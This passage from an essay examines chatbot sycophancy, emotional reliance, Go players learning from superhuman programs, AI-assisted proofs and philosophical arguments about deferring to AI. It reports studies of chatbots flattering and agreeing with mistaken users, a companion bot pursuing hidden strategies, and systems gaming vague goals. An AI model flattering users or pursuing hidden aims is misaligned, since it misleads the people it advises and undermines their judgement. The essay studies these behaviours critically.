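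Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, which suggests that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. One explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which kind people often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone who is upset. A model trained to write like them may pick up both habits.

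The models were old by the standards of late 2026, and developers can train for accuracy and warmth together, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current products. But suppose Ruth is miserable about her father and writes that the operation never works for anyone. Warm models were most likely to agree with a user who was both sad and mistaken, as she is here. Their tone might not make her more obedient, but she would get worse advice.

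### Three or four weeks with a chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, assigning each to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal topics. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

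People still preferred asking friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others. The most likely reason is that they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew. Getting a friend's support also takes longer than getting a chatbot's, because the friend needs the situation explained and may object.

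The sycophantic chatbot also strengthened people's intentions to act on its advice. It left them more certain of their views than the challenging chatbot did, but no more certain, and no less humble about what they might have wrong, than the neutral one did. This supports the suspicion that criticism accounted for part of the gap in Cheng's experiments. Over these three weeks, flattery seems to have changed whom people wanted to consult more than how they reasoned.

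Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a model's social manner more precisely than instructing it to be friendly allows. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, such as joking, simulating emotion or claiming personal experiences. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction, they made five versions of the model, from one that was cold and formal to one that acted very eager for friendship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

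At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions much more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the lead was only 4 points, which supports the suspicion that a social manner becomes less appealing with use. But people felt sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by 6 points on average, and this sign of attachment grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. The researchers describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also see in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

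The social manner had a smaller effect on reliance, which the researchers measured by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the model, acted on its advice or used its information. Relationship-seeking raised this score by 2.7 points. Talking about emotional and personal matters rather than British politics raised it by 8.6 points, and the gap widened over the four weeks. What Ruth discusses with her chatbot may affect her reliance more than how affectionately it replies. But people who talk about their own lives have more opportunities to take advice than people who talk about tax policy, so the higher score needn't mean that they deferred more on each question.

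Giving the model access to earlier conversations did not detectably change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is some evidence against the idea that memory is what makes a chatbot like Ruth's attractive, although a month of short conversations provides much less material than a year of daily use.

### Two weeks without AI

These trials gave people a chatbot to talk to, whereas *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI assistants away from people who already used them. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the common services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

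Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely relative to the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. This small change would move a typical person from the middle of the loneliness distribution to about the 46th percentile. The group without AI also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. There was no detectable effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked.

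Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social lives had changed, some said they had gone to family or colleagues with questions they would normally have asked the AI, such as how to cook something. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact without offering companionship, because it answers questions that people used to ask each other. However, 42% of the answers described little or no change.

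This result is less reliable than a drug trial's would be. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who avoided AI for the full two weeks earned $80. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Of the people in the fourteen-day group who completed it, about 19% had used AI when they weren't supposed to. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on it most.

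### Loneliness is not loss of autonomy

One finding from the trial seems to bear directly on autonomy. At the follow-up, the fourteen-day group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both autonomy and competence. But the questionnaire measures autonomy as a psychological need, roughly the feeling that one acts by choice, and not whether people check what they are told or make decisions they would stand by. The groups did not differ in this way at the end of the fourteen days, and after correction for multiple tests the autonomy result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. People may also have scored higher because they were pleased to have just managed two weeks without a tool they used daily.

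The loneliness result doesn't show a gain in autonomy either. Someone who sees few people can still make up her own mind, and Hill's Deferential Wife defers to her husband despite having constant company. If Ruth gave up her chatbot and took every question to her sister, she would be less lonely but might defer just as much.

The two are connected, though, because other people are a check on bad advice. A friend who has known Ruth for twenty years may remember that she wanted to resign the last time her father was ill and was later glad she hadn't. If Ruth talks to friends less, or finds their objections tiresome after a month of agreement, she loses a source of evidence about herself. In a 592-person experiment from the same series as the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people felt less need to discuss their problem further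 than those who had talked to a neutral one, and expected that it would take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. Getting fewer second opinions would harm Ruth's epistemic independence even if she never felt lonely.

### The reply that people choose these relationships

Many users would object that nobody forced them. Adults choose their friends and therapists, including bad ones, and respecting their autonomy normally means respecting those choices. Some users also benefit. Kirk's team cites earlier studies that report less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among users of AI companions. A shy person might use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with her brother.

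Choice does seem to affect the benefits. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT every day, some about assigned personal topics and others about whatever they liked. According to its full title, the emotional support was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. That shift makes it harder to justify chatbot use by pointing to people's choices, because if using a chatbot changes whom they want to confide in, their later choices are partly a product of that use.

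After a brief trial, people may also choose a chatbot that they would not endorse after a long one. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and picked one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Wanting an easy conversation is not irrational, but it would be a mistake to read their choice as a considered judgement that this chatbot was the best adviser for a decision about surgery.

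Frankfurt distinguishes between having a desire and wanting to be moved by it. Someone who keeps returning to a companion she enjoys less and less may want the next conversation without wanting that desire to move her, like a smoker who wishes she could stop. The month-long trial is consistent with such a conflict but doesn't establish it, because the researchers asked people how they felt, not whether they approved of feeling that way. People also miss old friends whose company has become less exciting, so missing a companion they enjoy less doesn't by itself show a conflict.

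In a small study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) came closer to asking for approval. They had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot that followed hidden conversational strategies, such as pressing for more detail about feelings or changing the subject out of supposed boredom. The researchers then showed participants the strategies and the profiles that Day had built of them. Some felt empowered by the knowledge, while others felt disenchanted. On Christman's account, the first group's conversations may have been fully their own and the second group's less so, although everyone had chosen to take part and had talked to the same chatbot.

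The reply therefore succeeds for people who know how a companion works, still value it and keep other sources of advice, but it is weaker for people who have never learned that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone. Taking the chatbot away from them would be heavy-handed when they could be told this instead. However, Day's users learned it from researchers in an interview, and ordinary users have nobody to tell them.

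### Laws and developers' rules

New York and California were among the first American states to pass laws on companion chatbots, and both laws deal mainly with disclosure and safety. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues.

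California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Operators must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user every three hours to take a break and must take measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

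Ruth's chatbot remembers her father and asks after him, so it might count as a companion under the New York definition. The operator could comply by reminding her that it is a machine, but she has always known that. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that a reply came from an AI were swayed by its flattery as much as people who didn't. Neither law limits sycophancy, and Cheng's team wants regulators to require audits for it before a model's release.

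Developers' published rules address dependence directly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a standard close to the one in procedural theories of autonomy. It says Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included a section on real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Both also tell the models not to be sycophantic.

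These statements describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training may not produce that behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores answers during training. Anthropic had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to score alternative answers to 360 invented requests in which users invited the chatbot to take over their judgement. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often the responses accepted the invitation.

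## What Go and mathematics show about living with stronger machines

In most of the experiments described so far, the machine was no better than human experts, or researchers had set it up to make mistakes. Professional Go players have been learning from programs stronger than any human for about ten years, and in 2026 mathematicians found themselves in a similar position. Their experience suggests how people act when they have excellent reasons to think that a machine's judgment is better than their own.

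In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver, who recalls that teachers allowed this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake.

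Machines are still well ahead at Go. In July 2026, South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, the top human player, beat the open-source program KataGo by two games to one, but Lantz notes in *go lives* that he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, put this head start at about 17 points and reported that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. It also reported that human players try to avoid fighting because they believe the machine is superior. When an AI starts a fight or ignores a weak group of stones, they assume that it has worked everything out.

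### Scoring a human move

Researchers use Go programs that are stronger than any human player to judge human moves, including moves from games played long before the programs existed.

1. They give the program the position the human faced.
2. The program picks its own best move and estimates the chance of winning after it.
3. It estimates the chance of winning after the move the human actually played.
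4. The researchers subtract the second estimate from the first.

If the program estimates a 54% chance of winning after its own move and 51% after the human's, the human's move is three percentage points worse. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, call this difference the Human–AI Gap. They found that Korean professionals averaged a gap of about 3.5 percentage points per move between 2014 and 2020.

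The score depends on the program's evaluations, which are excellent but not perfect, and it gives no credit for moves that are objectively weaker but hard for a human opponent to answer. It also can't distinguish skill from imitation, since anyone who copied the program's every move would score perfectly. In 2020, a 13-year-old professional came close to doing this when she secretly used an AI program in an online match. Her average loss over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in the rest of her career.

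### Better moves and newer ones

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to score 5.8 million professional moves played from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The quality of these moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. After AlphaGo, that move came earlier. The novel moves also got better. They had been about 0.6 points worse than familiar moves at the same stage of the game before superhuman AI, but were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

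A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in these years, but the 2020 paper offers two clues that the programs helped. Players barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when they could study its games but couldn't use the program. They improved markedly after October 2017, when open-source programs let them try any move and see how the program would reply and how the odds would change. Professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve during this time.

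Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from seeing a machine's reasoning, and not just its actions. But the programs didn't explain anything in words. Players could test any "what if" against them immediately and as often as they liked, and this extra practice may have helped as much as the insight into how the programs chose their moves.

### Copying or understanding

Professionals play official matches without a program, so these scores measure what they can do alone. Go players got better, whereas the high-school students who practised with GPT-4 did worse without it. But some of the Go players' improvement may come from memorising a program's moves at home. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that professionals started to imitate AI's preferred moves, especially in the first 50 moves of a game.

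In the 2023 paper, the researchers tested in several ways whether memorization explains all of the improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the remaining moves also rose. Players also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the database, and they replied better when an opponent strayed from the program's preferred line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the historical record, so that a move a player had merely seen an AI make would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

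These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but players could still be memorising a lot. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or another program's first. And although the whole-board position may be new by move 21, one corner can still exactly match one the player has studied.

If players had absorbed general principles, they should also have improved in the middle of the game, where memory helps little. The 2020 paper found no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140. Perhaps the middle game is too hard, or two and a half years was too short. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on each other. Modern professionals leave more of these linked fights unresolved at once than their predecessors did. This is closer to how strong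 programs play, and it is hard to memorise. But the trend began around 2008, well before any program was superhuman, and human error rates still climb through the middle game as the fights accumulate.

Players probably did both, copying most in the opening and understanding some of what they copied. A better test, which none of these studies included, would be to show professionals unfamiliar positions and ask which of two moves the program prefers and why. Researchers would then move one stone so that the stated reason no longer applied. Only players who understood the reason, rather than just the pattern, would change their answers.

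### New moves, fewer styles

Players can become more original and more alike at the same time. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between novelty (how far a work departs from earlier ones) and diversity (how much the works in a group differ from each other). If a thousand players abandon tradition for the same new opening, novelty rises and diversity falls.

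In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the first eight moves Go players exchange in a corner became less varied after AI programs became available in 2017. The four most popular patterns had made up 8% to 13% of play for about 15 years, but their share then rose to 37%. One pattern that almost nobody had used before reached 18.7%. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

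The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the best players understand the programs' suggestions better. These players may also just be more diligent about memorising them.

Longer records make AI look less important. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. Diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo, and rose moderately afterwards. Beheim connects the earlier decline with the merging of many small communities of players into a few large ones. This is compatible with the abrupt change in corner patterns in 2017, since players can start from the same points as before and then continue differently.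 But the gradual growth of large communities doesn't explain that change. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) also suggests that AI affects how people play, since it found that the variety of openings on an online chess platform declined as its players gained experience with AI analysis.

Uniform play doesn't prove that anyone has stopped thinking. If one corner pattern is best, independent thinkers should converge on it, just as people who work out a sum separately get the same answer. Players weren't especially independent before AI, either. Beheim describes a move that had a respectable record and was growing in popularity until the great player Go Seigen criticised it in 1996, after which it promptly vanished from professional play. AI has made such human authorities easier to question. The article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* reports that analysing male experts'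 moves with AI has helped to destroy their air of infallibility, and that women, long the underdogs in Go, have benefited greatly from training with it.

Some players nevertheless feel they have lost something. Lee Sedol complains in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* that Go has become "a game with a predetermined answer" and is now mostly about how closely one studies AI. In Lee (2024), *8 years later*, he is more positive and describes players using AlphaGo to look for new ideas, though Google, which owns DeepMind, published that piece. The Go professor Nam Chi-hyung says in the article on rewired players that even the best of them haven't worked out the general principles behind AI's moves. If so, they often follow advice they can't explain.

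Lee's complaint is about the purpose of playing as well as skill. The programs are built only to win, and Beheim points out that their advice doesn't account for human preferences for elegance or excitement. A player who cares only about winning loses little by adopting that aim, but one who wanted to play beautifully, and gave this up because the program's estimate of their chance of winning fell, may have let the program decide what they play for, which it was never built to do.

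### Proofs that need no trust

A Go player who adopts KataGo's opening relies on the program's record, whereas mathematicians can accept a machine's proof without relying on the machine's record.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

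A proof checker relies on the fact that an argument can be easy to follow even when it is extremely hard to find. The author writes the theorem in the formal language, then writes a proof in which each step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes them as 2*m* and 2*n*, uses the distributive rule to turn 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*), and observes that this is also twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel tests each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

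The author's honesty, reputation and eloquence make no difference, so even a machine that could talk people into anything would have to produce valid steps. People still have to trust that the kernel works, which they can test by running other checkers, and that the proof adds no illegitimate axioms. They also have to check that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, because a valid proof of a subtly different theorem would pass too. Experts can read the statement and its definitions far more easily than 17 million lines of proof.

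Most people who now believe the hypothesis have never run Lean, so they defer to those who have. But they don't need to defer to Claude or Anthropic, because anyone with the skill and a computer can repeat the check. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, did so and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

### Knowing that and knowing why

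Reading the original proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take nearly 600 days, and a reader could finish without learning why the theorem is true. Understanding a proof involves knowing which ideas are essential to it, what would fail if an assumption changed, and where else the method might apply. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that even Alpöge, who guided the approach, said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

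People can come to understand a proof later. Rubinstein also checked a version that appeared five days after the first and was only 76,000 lines long, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed. A shorter proof isn't always clearer, but people have a realistic chance of studying it.

Another case from 2026 is better evidence of understanding. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. People can't usually strengthen an argument they have only copied, so this resembles the Go player who replies well after her opponent leaves the memorised line.

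Mathematicians also had to trust each other's work before AI. The classification of finite simple groups, a landmark theorem, rested on about 15,000 pages of published arguments that few people could have read in full. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that it used AI agents to turn these into a computer-checked proof, and that the work exposed errors, most of them minor. In this case, machines reduced how much mathematicians had to take on trust.

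A proof checker such as Lean tests only whether a theorem follows from its axioms, so it can't determine who deserves credit for the proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

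### Questions without a checker

Go players agree on what counts as winning, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Checking also takes little effort in both fields, though the check is weaker in Go because the final score shows who won but not which of a hundred moves was the mistake. Players therefore need many games, or a stronger program, to find out whether an opening is good.

The answers to Ruth's questions are harder to check. She can say roughly what success would mean for her back, and medical researchers can compare many patients who had the operation with others who didn't, though she will never learn how the other choice would have turned out for her. The job decision has no agreed measure of success. Two people with the same salary, the same offer and an equally sick father could reasonably choose differently because they care about different things.

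Ruth can still check parts of the decision, such as the figures for her pension and mortgage. She could even write the rest as a formal argument: she should choose the job with the more secure income, her present job has it, so she should stay. Lean could check that the conclusion follows, but not whether she should accept the first premise, which is what she has to decide.

Moral and political disagreements often depend on premises like this one. Voters might agree about how much a tax cut would lengthen hospital waiting times and still disagree about whether the cut would be worth the longer waits. Without an agreed standard for judging that, it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to be superhuman at it, even if the machine could predict waiting times far better than any economist.

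The lack of a standard also makes such machines harder to train. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers. The surprises were often discoveries when the goal was precise and the checking rigorous, but systems given a vague goal tended to find ways of scoring well without doing what their makers wanted. Developers have no measure of good personal advice as clear as a win in Go, and users' approval is a poor substitute, as the ratings in Sharma's study suggest.

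Go also helps to separate the effects of ability from those of social cues. KataGo shows its users numbers and board positions, without praise or personal conversation, yet it led professionals to change openings they had spent their careers learning. Superior ability can therefore produce a great deal of deference without any social cues. Neither field shows what happens when a machine has both, or when its users lack the training and colleagues that professionals have.

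As with OmegaAI and its vaccine, someone who reads that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis may trust its advice more on whether to leave her firm. But mathematicians could accept that proof without trusting Claude.

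## Whether deferring to a more capable system is a loss of autonomy

Unlike mathematicians, who can check Claude's proofs, Ruth can't check most of what a chatbot tells her about her back. Suppose she has good evidence that it answers such questions correctly far more often than she does. Some philosophers think she should then simply believe it, and that she would still be governing herself if she did.

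### The case for deference

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people do what they have most reason to do more often by following its instructions than by judging each case themselves. Its instructions then replace the reasons they are based on, which Raz called preemption. If a pharmacist has already taken Ruth's pain into account in telling her not to combine two painkillers, Ruth shouldn't weigh the warning against her pain, because she would be counting the pain twice.

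Linda Zagzebski extended preemption to beliefs. If Ruth conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out herself, the authority's view should replace her own reasons for and against the belief. Zagzebski considers this compatible with autonomy, because Ruth herself judges that the source deserves her trust.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls the same view about machines "AI preemptionism". Its main support is the track-record argument, which Lange credits to Raz and Zagzebski. On this argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own judgement will make you less accurate. The argument seems even stronger for AI, since a machine doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a human expert. Lange adds that machines work without social or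 economic pressures, but that is doubtful for a chatbot whose owner earns a fee when users change jobs.

Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to humanity in his book *Superintelligence*. As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. Bostrom was writing about which values to build into such a system, and he wanted to leave much of the thinking to the system because people could easily get these values wrong. But his principle concerns a superintelligence's beliefs, and users only learn what it tells them. If it had reasons to mislead people, its knowledge would make its advice more dangerous.

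### Disagreeing with a better judge

Suppose Ruth and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Ruth gets 70% right, and the AI gets either 90% or 99% right. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether Ruth is right or wrong, the average results are as follows.

| Result | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 693 |
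| Only the AI right | 270 | 297 |
| Only Ruth right | 70 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 3 |

Because there are only two possible answers, Ruth and an AI disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Ruth disagrees with the weaker AI 340 times and is right 70 times, or about 21%. She disagrees with the stronger one 304 times and is right seven times, or about 2%.

Compromising makes her less accurate. Suppose she reasons that she is right in about a fifth of her disagreements with the weaker AI, and so keeps her own answer in a fifth of them, chosen at random. She will be right in about 14 of these cases, whereas the AI would have been right in 54. Overall, she will get about 860 answers right, instead of the 900 she would get by always following the AI.

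The result doesn't depend much on the errors being independent. Even if the weaker AI made all its mistakes on questions that Ruth got right, she would be right in only 100 of their 400 disagreements.

It matters more whether Ruth can tell which questions she is good at. She should keep her own answer on any type of question where she is more accurate than the AI. If she gets 95% of accounting questions right and the AI gets 90%, she will be right in about 68% of their disagreements about accounting. If the AI gets 99% right, she will be right in only about 16% of them, even though accounting is her profession.

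The calculation therefore doesn't show that Ruth should ignore her own reasons. Someone who weighed all her evidence perfectly could never expect to do worse than someone who ignored part of it. Defenders of preemption can reply that nobody weighs evidence perfectly. People tend to overrate their own estimates, so they may do better by just following the authority than by trying to weigh all the evidence and doing it badly.

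### Lange's four conditions

Lange rejects AI preemptionism for three reasons. First, an AI may have overlooked something its user knows, and its excellent record may lead her to assume that it has considered everything. Second, people can belong to a community that trusts bad authorities, and they may never notice this if AI systems select what they read. Third, if an AI gives a verdict without reasons, someone who drops her own reasons has none left. This last objection applies better to a program that labels scans than to Ruth's chatbot, which explains its advice at length. However, the chatbot's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer.

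Lange concludes that users should treat an AI's answer as a weighty reason alongside their own reasons, not as a replacement for them. In practice, users should defer to a system that has proven reliable unless one of four conditions holds.

1. **Domain mismatch:** the question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
2. **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
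3. **Conflicting authority:** a person or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. **Novel evidence:** the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemption than it may sound, since the user otherwise defers. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a restricted form of preemption in which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited set of cases. Ruth could often get the same advice under either view.

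She could apply the four conditions to a superhuman system, at least partly. She may not know which branches of medicine researchers have tested it on, but she can easily find out that nobody has shown it can judge whether someone should leave their firm, so she shouldn't defer to it about leaving hers.

Detecting errors is harder. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback relied as much on a bad assistant as on a good one. Ruth would depend on researchers or regulators to find and publish the system's mistakes.

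As AI improves, it becomes harder to find a comparably reliable authority that disagrees with it. If the chatbot is better than every surgeon, then a surgeon who disagrees with it is not comparably reliable, and the condition gives Ruth no reason to hesitate. Only disagreement from another AI could give her one, and that AI may share the chatbot's mistakes.

Novel evidence is the most useful condition for Ruth. Lange suggests giving the system new facts and asking it to reassess. Ruth could tell the chatbot, for example, that she may soon have to lift her father out of bed. But if she also says she would rather have the operation now, and the chatbot changes its recommendation, she can't tell whether the new fact or her stated preference caused the change. She would learn more by describing her situation in a new conversation without revealing what she wants.

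Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard for justified deference. Some medical imaging systems come close because they have a narrow task, have gone through rigorous clinical trials and let clinicians question odd results. Lange also argues that the four conditions give humans a reason to keep overseeing AI, since someone has to notice when one of them holds. He expects this oversight to help experts keep their skills. But the reason for oversight weakens as the machine improves. A clinician who is right in 2% of her disagreements with the AI will do more harm than good by overruling it, unless she can recognise those cases.

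### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than oneself to reach the truth in some domain. Philosophers have traditionally expected such a source to know or understand more than the people it advises. If language models have no beliefs, they know nothing and can't be authorities by that standard. According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald proposes changing the standard. In Hauswald's account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth reliable enough to justify believing what they suggest.

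Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this reduces authority to reliability. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, but nobody would call a tree an authority. Hauswald could perhaps reply that tree rings show only a tree's age, whereas a chatbot can respond to almost anything Ruth asks.

Mizrahi objects that language models produce "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the title of a response published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". The question seems fair, since a thermometer is also indifferent to the truth and people rightly believe its readings.

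Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems have real expertise, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They think a person who has successfully made an AI part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A summary by Ferrario's institute, IBME's *New Publication*, adds that an AI alone can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar objection by another philosopher, saying that people who compare AI with experts mean that it can be a source of authority, not that it is an expert.

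This objection doesn't defeat the track-record argument, which depends only on a record of right answers. But a system's lack of understanding would matter in cases unlike those in the record. A surgeon who understands why an operation works can adapt it to an unusual patient, while a system that only matches patterns might fail without warning. However, Ferrario and colleagues were writing in 2024 about accurate predictions, and it is harder to say that a system lacks intellectual abilities if it helps prove the Riemann hypothesis.

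Lack and colleagues think people can legitimately grant a technology authority over a task if they understand well enough what it does and what it can't do. Ruth could meet this requirement for a program that measures discs on a scan, but it is much harder to meet for a general chatbot, which will answer questions about discs, marriages and tax in the same confident tone.

Another objection is that machines can't take responsibility for what they tell people. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) goes further, concluding that humans must have the final say however capable AI becomes, because nobody can delegate accountability to a system that can't bear it. Unlike Lange's argument for oversight, this objection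 doesn't weaken as machines improve. But it shows only that someone must answer for the advice. A hospital could accept legal liability for its AI's recommendations, and Ruth could then defer to the AI much as she defers to a surgeon.

### Identifying a trustworthy authority

Ruth has to decide which system to trust before she can defer to it, and she can't decide by checking its medical answers. *Facing AI* (2023) argues that laypeople lack reliable indicators for identifying the relevant experts. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority.

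One way to ease the tension is to distinguish evidence about the source from evidence about the question. Ruth can study how a chatbot performed in medical trials without having an opinion about spinal discs. But she can't always separate the two. If the chatbot told her to treat her back by jumping off a roof, she should conclude that the chatbot was broken, and to do that she would have to rely on her own knowledge that the fall could injure her. A person who had set aside all her own reasons could not recognise even an absurd mistake like this.

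Bell thinks a layperson can often choose between two AI systems by treating each as if it were a human adviser. With human experts, a layperson can ask whether others agree with them, how often they have been right and whether they have an interest in the answer. The same questions are useful for AI, although the interests that matter are mostly those of the company that built the system, and the layperson may not know them.

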